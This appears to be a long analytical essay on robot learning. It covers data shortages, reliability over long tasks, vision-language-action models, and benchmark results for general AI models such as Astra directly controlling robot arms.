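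Goldberg has also given a reason not to treat the data gap as a forecast. In a talk reported in Leiphone's *UC Berkeley Ken Goldberg 教授：具身数据规模落后十万年，你仍然相信数据万能吗？*, he said that Tesla had about 50 times as much driving data as the robotaxi company Waymo, yet Waymo's cars often needed less human intervention. He acknowledged that Waymo's lidar may be part of the reason. Goldberg meant this as a defence of engineering, but if good engineering can make up for having a fiftieth of the data, robots may need far less data than language models used.

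General models could make the shortage matter even less. In Goldberg's recent work, language models write code for robots, which draws on the models' existing knowledge of programming and the world. If this works well enough, his estimate applies to an approach that robotics may not need.

### The last few percent

To raise a robot's success rate from 99% to 99.99%, its developers must eliminate 99 of every 100 remaining failures, and they will usually have fixed the common ones already. Small failure rates also add up over long jobs. If a chore has 20 steps and the robot gets each one right 99% of the time, it will fail at the chore almost one time in five.

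Lee's main example is Waymo. Ten years ago its software handled 99% of cases correctly, and people thought they could extrapolate to 99.99%, but the time this would take proved very hard to predict. Waymo's technology now works, but Lee expects it will take years more before most taxis are driverless, because the company still has to increase production and win regulators' approval.

Self-driving cars must be unusually reliable because a single mistake can kill. A robot in a chip factory also has much less room for error than one in a warehouse, because one silicon wafer can be worth tens of thousands of dollars. Goldberg told A3 that a warehouse can tolerate dropping several percent of its packages, and that Ambi's machines became worth buying once they picked up more than 90% successfully. They still drop a package a few times an hour, and people help out. Useful robots can therefore spread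 long before they are as dependable as Waymo's cars. But an AI that had to manage without people would also need a way to handle the robots' mistakes, such as dropped packages.

If Cotra is right that self-driving cars were slow to arrive mainly because of their "brains", a general model that can reason about unfamiliar situations might learn to handle the last few percent of cases faster than Waymo did.

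Robots may also struggle with jobs that last for hours. Understanding AI points out that the most impressive robot demonstrations involve tasks that take people a few minutes, while rebuilding an engine takes hours. Théophile Gervet, president of the start-up Genesis AI, is not worried, because he expects robot companies to supply skills that last five or ten minutes and general AI companies to supply the long-term planning. Understanding AI argues that the work may not divide so neatly, because people often discover something partway through a step that changes the whole plan.

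### Cheap machines and human helpers

Even a robot that works may spread slowly. Six years before his conversation with Cotra, Lee visited George Mason University to see Starship's delivery robots, boxes on wheels that brought people lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and Lee wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee can't say exactly why, but he suspects a mixture of repairs, reliability, the human labour needed to look after the robots, and thin profits.

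Humanoids would have far more parts to break. Lee imagines one that has to go back to the factory every week because an elbow motor has worn out. Nobody would buy it, however good its software. A human body can work for decades and repair many of its own injuries.

Collier replied that delivering lunch was never very profitable, but automating a chip factory might be. AI companies want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can make, and companies trying to build factories in America have run short of trained workers. This weakens the comparison with Starship, because a company that would not pay for a mechanic to save a delivery fee might pay for one to keep a chip factory running. Lee agreed that more chip factories would be profitable, but he was not sure that a shortage of manual labour was holding them back.

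He also expects simpler machines to outcompete humanoids. A robot bolted to the floor is cheaper, tougher and easier to repair, and can often do 90% of a task if a person sets a box of parts beside it. A company that already has such a machine gains little by replacing that person with a humanoid. Industry could continue this way until machines did 95% to 99% of most jobs, while people remained essential for the rest. Those people would also have to be where the work is, so a mine in Chile that needs a person for 1% of its work would need that person in Chile.

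Brooks likewise expects wheels and simple grippers to prevail, partly for safety. Today's walking robots use powerful motors to keep their balance, and a robot twice as tall has about eight times the mass, so it can do far more damage when it falls. He advises people to stay three metres away from a full-sized walking robot. A developer of the Digit humanoid replied in a comment on his essay that factories already accept robots that work behind barriers. The danger of falls is a serious obstacle to selling robots for homes and hospitals, but it would hardly slow an AI running a site with no people.

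Lee's argument about helpers holds only if they are cheap and available. They would become expensive and scarce if production grew so much that labour ran short, as in Binder's calculation. Every remaining manual task would then slow growth, and companies would have a strong reason to automate it. Lee also accepts that cheap, reliable humanoids with poor hands could do most tasks if engineers redesigned other machines to suit them, for instance with bigger knobs. He would take a rapid rise in the number of humanoids as a sign that he was wrong.

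### Tacit knowledge

Lee's last argument would apply even if robots had perfect bodies. If everyone who works in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, Lee thinks the rest of humanity could well need decades to restart the chip factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things that no textbook contains, such as the settings that stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault. An AI that lost its human workers might face the same problem, and Lee thinks much of the economy depends on this kind of knowledge.

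Cotra has two replies. The first is that AI systems will already have learned what the workers know, because automating their jobs is profitable and companies will train AI to do them. This is plausible for chip factories, where the rewards are large, but less so for the thousands of companies that supply them. The valves and chemicals these suppliers make are just as necessary, but their owners have less reason to pay for such training. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do much of that work.

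Cotra's second reply is that AI may become very good at working things out. It would approach an unfamiliar machine by reading the textbooks, doing the job badly at first, and improving by trial and error. The rest of humanity could do the same in Lee's thought experiment, so she has to assume that AI would learn much faster than people. It might, since thousands of copies could study different machines at once and share what they found. But each experiment would still take as long as the machine took to run it, and a fault that shows up only in finished chips takes a long time to trace.

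Lee's "decades" is a guess, and he says he doesn't know the industry well enough to have a strong view. The sudden disappearance of every worker is also the hardest case for the AI. If people and AI ran the factories together for ten years first, the AI could record every setting and repair, and much of the workers' tacit knowledge would be documented by the time they left.

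## Do models trained on robot data generalise, and are they reliable?

Robot companies can train a robot for a specific task with enough effort. Understanding AI points out that this is of limited use, because conventional automation already does most of the individual tasks that would justify the effort. In May 2026 its reporter watched a robot from the Chinese company Galbot fetch boxes in a pharmaceutical warehouse. The robot took about 40 seconds per box, and Galbot had to retrain it for every product the warehouse added.

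A model that carried its skills over to new rooms, objects, tasks or bodies would not need this retraining. It would also need fewer examples of each situation, so Goldberg's data gap would matter less.

### How a VLA works

In 2022 Google researchers connected a language model to a robot in a system called SayCan. The model could break a job such as cleaning up a spill into steps and had enough general knowledge to choose a rag over a placemat. But it could not move the robot's arm, so separate software had to turn "pick up a rag" into movements. A year later, as Understanding Robots recounts, Google researchers built RT-2, the first vision-language-action model (VLA), which produced the movements itself.

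Developers usually start a VLA from a general vision-language model, which can already recognise a sponge in a picture and interpret an instruction about it. They then fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. Each example is a demonstration that combines an instruction, the camera images and the movements a person made the robot perform. Most of these recordings come from teleoperation, according to ChinaTalk. RT-2's developers used 130,000 demonstrations. During training, the model predicts the next movement, and the training software adjusts the model wherever the prediction differs from what the person did. The finished VLA outputs numbers for the gripper's position and rotation instead of words.

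RT-2 came in several sizes, from five billion to 55 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. The largest version was the most capable, but it needed four AI chips outside the robot and could output only one to three commands a second. A mug dropped from table height hits the floor in less than half a second, so it could land before the robot received its next command.

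Later developers made the models smaller and had them output movements in short sequences called chunks. Physical Intelligence's first VLA, π0, has 3.3 billion parameters and takes 73 milliseconds to produce one second of movement. The robot can carry out one chunk while the model prepares the next. But a long chunk makes the robot slow to react if something slips, because the model generates the later movements without feedback from the earlier ones.

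Another solution is to pair a slow model with a fast one, as Binder expects. In 2025 Figure's *Helix* described such a system, whose fast model issues 200 commands a second. Physical Intelligence's π0.7, released in April 2026, is divided in a similar way. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* describes a vision-language model with four billion parameters and an 860-million-parameter model that generates the motions.

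A model has to be small to run on board, because a robot can carry only so much computing hardware and battery. A larger model can run on a distant server, but this delays every command and, as Shi noted, requires a connection. The largest VLAs in wide use have about 15 billion parameters, while estimates for Astra are in the trillions. According to Understanding Robots, this is why VLAs move plausibly but plan poorly and lack the adaptability of the best general models. Some companies now accept the delay. Google DeepMind's newest robot model runs in the cloud, and so do most of the applications in Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), though some customers had trouble with their network connections.

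A robot trained to copy people can make a small error that leaves it in a position no demonstrator was in, and its next movement is then likely to be worse. Many developers therefore add reinforcement learning after the fine-tuning. The robot attempts the task itself, and training makes the movements from successful attempts more likely. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence used this method to make a model called π\*0.6 faster and more successful at real tasks. Five months later, according to The Decoder, a single π0.7 model matched the specially tuned versions of π\*0.6 at folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes. Physical Intelligence had also trained π0.7 on slow and failed attempts, labelled as such, which earlier projects would have thrown away.

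### New rooms and new objects

Figure tested a new model, Helix 2.5, in 30 unfamiliar homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The toys, towels and bedding were also new to the robots, Wallstreetcn's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务* reports.

Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) sets out the rules of Figure's test. Depending on the chore, the robot had to put all of 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, fold each towel with its corners within an inch of each other, or pull the pillows and duvet up to the top third of the bed and smooth the cover. It had up to a minute per toy and three minutes per towel. An attempt failed if the job was only partly finished or a person stepped in for safety. For each chore, Figure used the same fixed version of the model in all 30 homes. The 56% success rate comes from 237 successful attempts out of 420, according to Леви's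 *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*.

Figure also tested whether Index, its collection of videos of people doing everyday work, had made the difference. It trained a second model in the same way, including the practice at the three chores, but without the videos. That model succeeded in only 8% or 9% of attempts, depending on the account. Since the evaluations were blind, this is good evidence that the videos helped.

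The comparison doesn't show that human video is a better starting point than a vision-language model, because the second model started from random numbers. Figure has some weaker evidence on that question. Its previous model, Helix 02, did start from a vision-language model. Helix 2.5 matched its success rate on the same task with half as much task data, even though Helix 02 had practised in the place where Figure tested it.

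Brooks predicted that robots would not learn dexterity from video. Helix 2.5 doesn't refute this, because none of its chores depends much on the sense of touch. The one-inch tolerance for towels falls within the range that Holson gave when explaining why laundry is easy. Figure also chose the chores and ran the trials itself. According to Market Business News, the company accepts that general humanoid robotics remains unsolved.

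An earlier experiment shows which kinds of data help in unfamiliar situations. In April 2025 Physical Intelligence trained several versions of its π0.5 model, leaving out one type of data each time. The full model followed instructions in 94% of unfamiliar cases. Leaving out images and text from the web lowered the rate to 80%, though it made no difference in familiar cases. The rate fell to 67% without data from other types of robot, and to 33% without data from fixed robots in many other homes. So collecting data in a variety of places may matter as much as the number of hours collected.

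### New tasks

In September 2025 Holson published the Humanoid Olympics, a list of 15 chores that he thought were beyond robots at the time. Most would be easy for an eight-year-old. Three and a half months later, Physical Intelligence had demonstrated 10 of them, with the average success rate of 52% mentioned earlier.

The company trained its robot separately for each chore, so the result shows how quickly a model can learn a new skill, not what it can do without practice. Training it to turn a sock inside out took 176 successful demonstrations, or about eight hours of data. Understanding AI reports that the robot took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all the chores. The robot completed 72% of the work on average when partial progress is counted, which means its failed attempts got a little over 40% of the way.

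Hardware explains some of the gaps. Physical Intelligence said its gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, and that the robot could peel an orange only with a metal tool, which the rules didn't allow.

Holson issued a harder list of tasks in January 2026, including hammering a nail and catching an egg without breaking it. More than seven months later, Understanding AI could find no announced solution to any task on the list. Figure's robots have since made beds, another of the tasks, but under Figure's rules instead of Holson's.

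In August 2026 two start-ups, Generalist and Skild, presented models that can attempt a new task after a single demonstration. Generalist has published success rates for its model, GEN-1.5. Bai (2026), in *Il robot impara gesti osservando per pochi secondi*, explains that a person performs the task once with a pair of hand-held grippers, which takes three to 12 seconds. The recording goes into the model's 30-second short-term context, just as a user might put an example into a chatbot's prompt. Without further training, GEN-1.5 succeeded in 59% of attempts on average across ten short tasks. After ten small training updates on about five minutes of data per task, the average rose to 83%.

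GEN-1.5 can also adapt what it has learned. In one demonstration, researchers taught a robot to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush, then replaced the brush with a banana, and the robot swept with that instead. When they gave it a dustpan, it pushed the blocks onto it with its other hand and tipped them into the bowl.

However, Generalist had already trained the model on more than half a million hours of physical work, and the ten updates changed its parameters by less than 0.15%, according to Xataka's *Hasta ahora había que entrenar a un robot para cada tarea nueva*. Wallstreetcn's *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展* reports that Generalist compares the demonstration to reminding the model of something it almost knows how to do. The result is therefore little evidence of how well the model would handle tasks unlike anything in its training data. Journalists from Wired saw the robots perform inconsistently,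 and Generalist confirmed that skills learned this way are less reliable than trained ones.

Models are trained on so much data that it is hard to know which tasks are new to them. π0.7 put a sweet potato in an air fryer in 5% of attempts on its own and in 95% with a person guiding it, according to Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026). Physical Intelligence said it had found only two training episodes in which a robot closed an air fryer, along with some data from another collection. In a video from that collection, The Decoder saw an arm open an air fryer's drawer and put a bottle inside, which is very similar to the task.

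The company admits that it can hardly be certain what is new to the model, but argues that generalisation means recombining known skills. Whether a robot can learn new skills or only recombine known ones may not matter in a kitchen, but it would matter for an AI that had to repair unusual industrial equipment without people, because few recordings of such work exist.

### New bodies

Skills have begun to transfer between robots as well. Physical Intelligence tested π0.7 on folding T-shirts with a pair of industrial arms for which the company had collected no folding data. The model succeeded in 80% of attempts, about as often as experienced teleoperators did when they first tried the task on those arms. That fits Binder's claim that a capable mind can quickly learn to operate an unfamiliar machine. But this was only one task, and the model had already learned to fold clothes with other robots.

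Academic researchers are working on the same problem. *RDT2* describes a model meant to control different robot arms without new training for each. It was trained on more than 10,000 hours of household work that people recorded with a hand-held device. Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2* reports that Google DeepMind's July 2026 model still needs a few hours of training to adapt to a new two-armed robot. That would matter little to a factory with a thousand identical robots, but more to a workshop where every machine is different.

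### How much data companies collect

Companies now collect human data on a scale that teleoperation never reached. Figure said in *Introducing Index* that people were uploading 30 minutes of video every second through its app, or nearly five years of video a day. At that rate, Figure receives 10,000 hours of video, equal to the amount of teleoperation data in Goldberg's estimate, in under six hours. By September the rate had risen to 35 minutes a second. Video is not equivalent to teleoperation data, because it contains no robot movements and, as Brooks objects, no record of touch.

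Much of the material is also unusable. Maniformer, the Chinese company that has gathered more than a million hours, pays people 80 yuan (about $12) for each usable hour of housework, but rejects much of what they send, for example because they worked too fast or with poor form. Figure filters its videos for quality, has staff check for fraud, discards clips too similar to earlier ones and rebalances the rest so that common tasks don't dominate. Neither Figure nor ChinaTalk gives the percentage rejected, so the headline totals exceed the useful data by an unknown amount.

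Human video may need a large base of training to be useful. In December 2025 Physical Intelligence found that a model with little robot training represented human and robot movements as unrelated. After training on more, and more varied, robot data, it began to represent them similarly, and the human video started to help. Figure got its improvement without that earlier robot training, perhaps because Index is so large. The two experiments are too different to show which approach is better.

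### Whether more data keeps helping

A scaling law is a regular relationship between the amount of training data and a model's performance. AI companies spent heavily on language models because scaling laws let them predict the benefit of a bigger training run before paying for it. Robotics companies would like to be able to make the same kind of prediction before they spend.

Figure trained four models on increasing portions of Index, with the largest portion eight times the size of the smallest. It measured how far each model's predicted movements differed from the real ones in data held back from training. The error fell predictably with each doubling of the training data. Figure used the smaller runs to forecast the error of the model trained on the most data before training it, and the forecast was off by 0.54% of the total change in error across the four models.

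This result is precise, but it covers only an eightfold increase, or three doublings. It also measures prediction error rather than completed chores. Most of a chore is easy to predict, such as moving a hand through empty air, but success can depend on the fraction of a second when the fingers close on the edge of a towel. A model's average error could therefore fall while the model still fails at that moment.

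In November 2025, Generalist reported that more data, larger models and more computing power improved performance on a range of tasks. In April 2026, its GEN-1 model, trained on more than 500,000 hours of data, achieved an average success rate of 99% on several simple tasks, up from 64% for the previous generation. The extra data may not explain all of this gain, because the two generations may differ in other ways. These results make further improvement likely as companies collect more data, but they don't show how much a robot would need for harder work such as repairing machinery.

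### Reliability in long jobs

Robot models are already dependable at some narrow jobs. Figure's Helix 02 ran a logistics operation autonomously for 200 hours, according to Infobae. An earlier Figure robot moved more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW plant in about 1,250 hours. These totals don't include how often it failed.

Success varies widely across a broader set of tasks, even for a single model. Google DeepMind's results for Gemini Robotics 2, the July model, include the following:

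| Task | Robot and hands | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrewing a light bulb | Humanoid, five-fingered hands | 92% |
| Inserting parts precisely | Two arms with grippers | 90% |
| Picking objects from a shelf | Humanoid, five-fingered hands | 76% |
| Picking objects from the floor | Humanoid, five-fingered hands | 46% |
| Closing a rubbish bag | Humanoid, five-fingered hands | 44% |
| Screwing in a light bulb | Humanoid, five-fingered hands | 36% |

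The same humanoid removed a bulb far more reliably than it fitted one, probably because fitting requires it to line up the thread.

The company released a successor in November, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) calls Google DeepMind's most capable VLA. According to ITHome's *谷歌最强 VLA 机器人模型*, its success rate was 30% to 100% higher than its predecessor's, depending on the type of task, and it worked 20% to 30% faster. These are relative gains, so even a doubling would raise a 36% success rate only to 72%. The general model Gemini 4 Argon helped by generating thousands of simulated practice sessions from real camera scenes. This is an early case of general AI speeding up robotics, as Cotra and others expect.

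At Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany, humanoids running the new model picked metal brackets from a bin and placed them in trays in the order the assembly line needed. They succeeded 96% of the time, so they failed about once in every 25 attempts.

Failures accumulate in longer jobs. If a job has *n* steps, and the robot completes each with probability *p* regardless of what happened before, the probability of finishing without a mistake is

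*P* = *pⁿ*

If a robot has a 97% chance of completing each of 20 steps, *P* is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%. At 99.9% per step, it is about 98%. In Figure's trials, robots put away all 15 toys in an average of 56% of attempts. By the same formula, that success rate would correspond to handling each toy correctly about 96% of the time.

The formula treats every mistake as final, but a robot that notices a mistake can often try again. Suppose it succeeds at 97% of steps on the first attempt, notices every failure and gets one more attempt with the same chance of success. Each step then succeeds 99.91% of the time, and the whole job about 98% of the time. If the robot notices only half of its failures, the job succeeds about 73% of the time. Improving a robot's ability to recover can therefore raise its success rate as much as making its hands more accurate. Figure reports progress on recovery, with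 robots that stepped back to get a better position and walked around a bed to correct a bad fold. A second attempt doesn't help once a robot has broken a glass or ruined a silicon wafer.

Long jobs also require memory. Understanding AI reports that Physical Intelligence's latest model could remember up to 15 minutes of its own work by compressing its observations into text. π0.7 could not make toast from a single command, but it could when a person gave it one step at a time. A general model could provide those steps. General models have also since outscored VLAs at direct control in one simulated test.

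For now, high reliability usually comes from concentrating on one job. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots* reports that Parada told journalists developers must choose between the greatest accuracy in particular situations and a wide range of tasks. Physical Intelligence's new service for robot companies is one way to handle that trade-off. Customers start with a broad model, train it on demonstrations they collect of their own task, and use its failures to decide what to record next.

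One customer, Almond, spent four days on this process and got its two-armed robot to remove the rough edges from spacers, parts that go into the same type of robot. Physical Intelligence published no success rates for these projects. People still choose the tasks and judge the failures. An AI would have to do both before it could add new skills to a robot workforce without human help.

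## Can a general model control a robot without robot training?

If a general model could control a robot without learning from recordings of robots or people at work, progress in general AI would improve robots with little extra effort, and the shortage of robot data would matter much less. Before September 2026, general models were useful for programming robots but very poor at controlling a robot arm directly.

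### Robot dogs

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes a one-day contest between two teams of Anthropic researchers, none of them robotics experts. Each team had to program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball, and only one team could use Claude, the company's general model. That team completed seven of eight tasks and the other completed six. On the tasks both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Claude helped most with connecting a laptop to the dog and reading its sensors. The other team struggled with this for so long that the organisers gave it a hint. By the end of the day, the dog programmed with Claude could find the ball and push it around by itself, but could not bring it back.

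Anthropic later repeated most of the tasks without human programmers. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) connected a laptop running a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, to the dog. A researcher entered the first prompt and approved the model's commands. On the four tasks that both human teams had finished, Opus took less than ten minutes in total, while the faster team had taken about three hours. Anthropic had made no special effort to make its models better at robotics, so the gain came from general progress.

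Opus still could not get the dog to fetch the ball. Its program moved the dog behind the ball and knocked the ball roughly towards the starting point, but with too little control. A researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that worked, so the dog was capable of the task.

Project Fetch mainly tested programming. Claude had to find the right software and tell the robot dog where to go, but it never had to work out how to move the dog's legs.

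### Direct control before Astra

In July 2026, *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues) tested models from several companies on that harder problem. The models could control the robots by choosing each movement themselves, writing a program that chose the movements, training a small controller, or steering a controller that someone else had trained.

In one test, the models controlled a simulated arm in 40 household tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove. When they chose each movement themselves, the best model succeeded in 5.5% of attempts and several never succeeded. Newer models were more likely than older ones to reach and grasp the right object, but they rarely completed the task.

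Part of the difficulty was locating objects. The researchers gave the models a cursor they could place on an object in the camera image to read its distance. With this tool, Claude Mythos Preview's success rate on ten of the tasks rose from 6% to 32%. Extra camera overlays, including depth maps, made little difference.

Legged robots also need quick reactions. Berman and colleagues estimate that balancing one requires about 83 commands a second, but the models could issue only 0.2 to 0.4, roughly 200 to 400 times too few. The researchers therefore paused the simulation while a model generated its next command. Even then, no model got a humanoid to stand up from the floor. Programs written by the models did better with the robot dog, and the best kept it balanced for nearly two seconds, about as long as the test lasted.

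Results improved greatly when the models used pretrained controllers. With a controller already trained for walking, they steered the dog to simple targets. With a VLA proposing the arm's movements, they completed many more of the household tasks. But the VLA did better alone than with any of the models, because the models overrode good proposals. The models were useful only on three new tasks that the VLA could never complete, where the strongest models had some success.

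The researchers also had the models control a real robot dog. One model detected a small rubbish bin but classed it as out of the way, then walked the dog into the bin, which the dog dragged for a couple of metres. Another detected its target's reflection in a glass door and made the dog charge at the door until someone stopped it. No model managed to steer the dog around the office corridors and back to the start.

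### How Astra controls an arm

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September. Within weeks, Zhang, Wang and colleagues had tested it on RoboDojo, a benchmark built mainly for specialised robot models (*An Unexpected Robot Policy*, 2026). RoboDojo has 42 simulated tasks, in which a two-armed robot works at a table, and 18 real-world tasks on three types of robot (*RoboDojo*, 2026). The official test runs each simulated task 50 times with the objects in different places, for a total of 2,100 attempts.

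RoboDojo reports a success rate and a score, which are easy to confuse. The success rate counts only attempts that meet every requirement. The score runs from 0 to 100 and gives partial credit on many tasks. In one run, a robot that had not finished putting three tubes into a rack scored 40 but counted as a failure.

Suppose the instruction is to pick up a pair of scissors, which counts as a success once the robot has lifted them ten centimetres. Control works as follows:

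1. The harness sends Astra three camera images, one from the robot's head and one from each wrist. It adds the position of each gripper in metres and the angles of the joints. Astra gets no measurement of depth, so it has to estimate from the images how far away the scissors are.
2. Astra replies with a target for one or both grippers, giving the position, the angle and how far the gripper should open. It might choose a point just above the scissors, with the right gripper open and facing straight down. It also adds a short note explaining the choice.
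3. Conventional software checks the target and rejects it if the arm can't reach it. Otherwise the software calculates the joint angles and a path, and sends the arm 25 commands a second until it has completed the movement.
4. The harness sends new images and reports how far the gripper ended up from its target, for instance 20 millimetres. Astra can then correct the position, lower the gripper, close it and lift.

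The cycle repeats until the robot succeeds, Astra gives up, or the attempt reaches its limit on replies or movement. The system uses no pretrained robot controller. The conventional software includes the geometry of the arm but no information about scissors or how to grasp them.

"Without robot training" here means only that Zhang and colleagues did not train Astra further for the test. Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI included robot data in Astra's original training, and the company had its own laboratory for collecting such data.

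### Astra's results on RoboDojo

Astra succeeded in 22.48% of attempts on average and scored 28.97, which put it ahead of all 40 specialised models on the public leaderboard. The best of those, DM0.5, succeeded in 19.34%. Two other general models, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-Flash, succeeded in only 0.88% and 1.92% of attempts with the same harness. The harness alone therefore can't explain Astra's result, and not all general models at the time had this ability.

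The success rates by type of task show that Astra and DM0.5 have almost opposite strengths:

| Type of task | Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% |
| Generalisation to changed conditions | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Many steps | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% |

The average gives each type of task equal weight. Without the open-ended tasks, DM0.5 would lead, about 24% to 20%. According to Understanding Robots, a couple more tasks of the kind that are hard for Astra could also have put another model first.

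The differences on single tasks are larger. Astra arranged number tiles to form the largest possible number in 60% of attempts, while no specialised model did so in more than 5%. But it built a tower of blocks in only 2% of attempts, compared with 79% for the best specialised model, and in one attempt it knocked the tower over while reaching for the next block. Astra never put all the tubes into the rack, which the best specialised model did in 59% of attempts.

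The comparison also favoured Astra slightly because Astra, unlike the specialised models, received a written description of each task and of how the benchmark would score it.

Astra could adapt to some unexpected changes during an attempt. Zhang and colleagues took eight versions of a pick-up task that it had already solved and interfered with the robot. Astra succeeded in all eight when they turned the camera images upside down, in four when they reversed the directions of its coordinates, and in three when they shifted every movement by about ten centimetres in a random direction. In one of the four successes with reversed coordinates, it wrote in its notes that it had confused forward and back. Eight attempts per condition is too few to estimate exact success rates, but a controller that didn't adjust to the results of its movements would probably have failed nearly all the attempts with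 random shifts.

Demonstrations did not help Astra. Across 340 matched attempts, its success rate was 22.9% without a demonstration, 17.9% when it was first given images and gripper positions from a successful attempt, and 12.9% when it was given a written description of one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Astra could usually already work out what the task required but failed to carry it out, or that it copied positions that were wrong for the new layout. Generalist's GEN-1.5, by contrast, relies on a demonstration to attempt a new task.

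### How much depends on the harness

In *JustRUA*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) suspected that the official harness caused much of Astra's trouble with precise work. They kept the same model, changed the software around it in steps, and tested each version with 111 attempts across all 42 tasks.

| Change, added to those above it | Score | Success rate | Minimum AI cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
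| Official harness | 29.7 | 22.5% | not reported |
| Keep every image from the attempt | 34.7 | 27.1% | $3.76 |
| Stop each movement after 0.8 seconds | 38.0 | 31.0% | $4.94 |
| Report what the grippers sense | 39.8 | 33.3% | $5.51 |
| Add estimated distances | 42.4 | 35.4% | $7.74 |
| Allow code and remove the limit on replies | 50.3 | 43.3% | $12.53 |

The official harness kept only the two latest sets of images, so Astra could not look back at an object that the arm had since hidden. It also let every movement finish before sending new images. When the path-planning software occasionally produced a wild sweep across the table, Astra could not intervene until it was over. Stopping each movement after 0.8 seconds let Astra correct mistakes sooner. This one change raised its score on precision tasks from 9.4 to 25.0, close to DM0.5's score.

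The next two changes mainly improved grasping. The first used the grippers' sensors to detect whether the fingers had closed on an object. The second used a separate model to estimate distances from the ordinary camera images. The estimates were wrong by tens of centimetres, but they correctly showed which surfaces were nearer, and this was enough to cut empty grasps from 41 to 16 over 42 attempts. Depth maps had barely helped the models that Berman and colleagues tested, so Astra may be better at using them.

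The last change let Astra write short programs during an attempt, and it used nearly all of them for geometry. To place the tubes, for example, it picked out points in the images and calculated the tubes' positions from the known position of the camera. This way, it put all three tubes into the rack on one layout where it had failed using estimated distances alone.

Giving Astra more elaborate help, with ready-made commands such as "pick" and "place" or with suitable grasps marked on the images, did not raise the score. Astra seems to need good information about the scene more than a simpler way to give commands.

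The final score of 50.3 is probably somewhat too high, because Wang and colleagues ran each version only once and used the same 111 attempts both to choose which changes to keep and to report the result. The last row also combines two changes. Even so, the overall improvement is large, and it came without any change to Astra.

It also makes results from different teams hard to compare. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, reached 64.9% on RoboDojo. Comparing that with Astra's original 22.48% would not show how much better the newer model is, because changes to the harness had already nearly doubled Astra's success rate. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) makes a related criticism of the autumn's reports on Astra, which is that each concentrates on a particular benchmark or setting and so gives only a partial account of what the model can do.

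The choice of tasks matters as much. In the Nvidia study that encouraged OpenAI, Astra succeeded in 74.8% of simulated attempts and the best specialised model in 51%. The study's tasks, a set called RoboLab-120, consist of picking objects up and putting them down. These tasks rarely require the fine alignment that Astra struggled with on RoboDojo, which probably explains much of why it succeeded more often here than on RoboDojo.

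### Which movements fail

*AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) examined individual movements by Astra across 12 benchmarks. Astra had to state the aim of each movement, such as closing the gripper on an eraser, and a second copy of Astra judged from the images whether the movement had achieved it. Human checkers initially agreed with the judge about success or failure in 79% of 400 sampled movements, and in more than 90% after reviewing the disagreements.

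Failed grasps were the most common problem in most benchmarks. Three in five of these failures happened as the gripper closed, typically because it was slightly too far to one side or at the wrong depth. In benchmarks that involved fitting parts together, the main problem was aligning them.

Astra was good at recovering from mistakes, correcting 57.7% of its failed movements before the attempt ended. Half of its successful attempts included at least one failure. Unlike many robots trained to copy people, it could usually look at the new situation and try again. However, it recovered from only about one in three alignment errors, and more time did not help.

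Movements that contradicted Astra's stated aim, such as touching the wrong object, made up only 0.2% of the failures. This figure doesn't show that Astra's plans are sound, because it excludes bad plans that Astra states and then carries out. When Wang and colleagues reviewed the 21 tasks on which their best harness still scored below 50, the most common cause, affecting eight tasks, was a plan that did not suit the arm. In one of them, the robot had to flip a game tile and add it to a row. One arm could not turn far enough to do both, and Astra never planned to pass the tile to the other arm. So a general model can understand a task well and still make plans that fail to account for the robot's physical limits.

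### Tests on real arms

Real robot arms sag under their own weight, their cameras drift out of alignment, and a wrong command can break something. Zhang and colleagues abandoned their real-world tests after Astra repeatedly commanded unsafe movements and damaged equipment, though nobody was hurt.

*The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest real-world comparison, from Robocurve, a company that tests AI models on robots. The study tested nine general models on six RoboDojo tasks with a pair of real arms. Each model had 20 attempts at each task, with up to 40 moves per attempt. Safety software limited how far an arm could travel in one move.

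Gemini 4 Argon had the highest average score, 48.4%, and Claude Opus 5.5 was 0.13 points behind. These scores include partial credit. For example, in a task that involved putting three objects in a safe and closing the lid, each object earned 25%. The models seldom completed whole tasks, usually because they ran out of moves or made a mistake they could not undo, such as knocking an object off the table. Leet and colleagues expect that a higher move limit would raise completion rates, but they kept it low because a robot that takes 20 minutes to do a simple job has little practical use.

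The results varied greatly between tasks. The five strongest models stacked bowls successfully in at least 70% of attempts, and the four weakest in at most 25%. The bowls' walls were so thin that the gripper gave the same reading whether it held a bowl or nothing. The stronger models checked by trying to lift the bowl, while the weaker ones often let go of a bowl they already held and tried to grasp it again. When the task was to stand bottles upright, the models stood up one bottle in six of 180 attempts and never stood up two, partly because the bottles were near the limit of the arms' reach.

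Leet and colleagues measured speed and cost per subtask, such as putting one object in the safe. Astra was the fastest when it ran on OpenAI's premium high-speed service, averaging 1.1 minutes per subtask at a cost of $4.51. Gemini 3.8 Flash cost 38 cents per subtask but took more than four minutes. Argon was the slowest, and it sometimes left the arms raised so long while computing its next action that one of them overheated.

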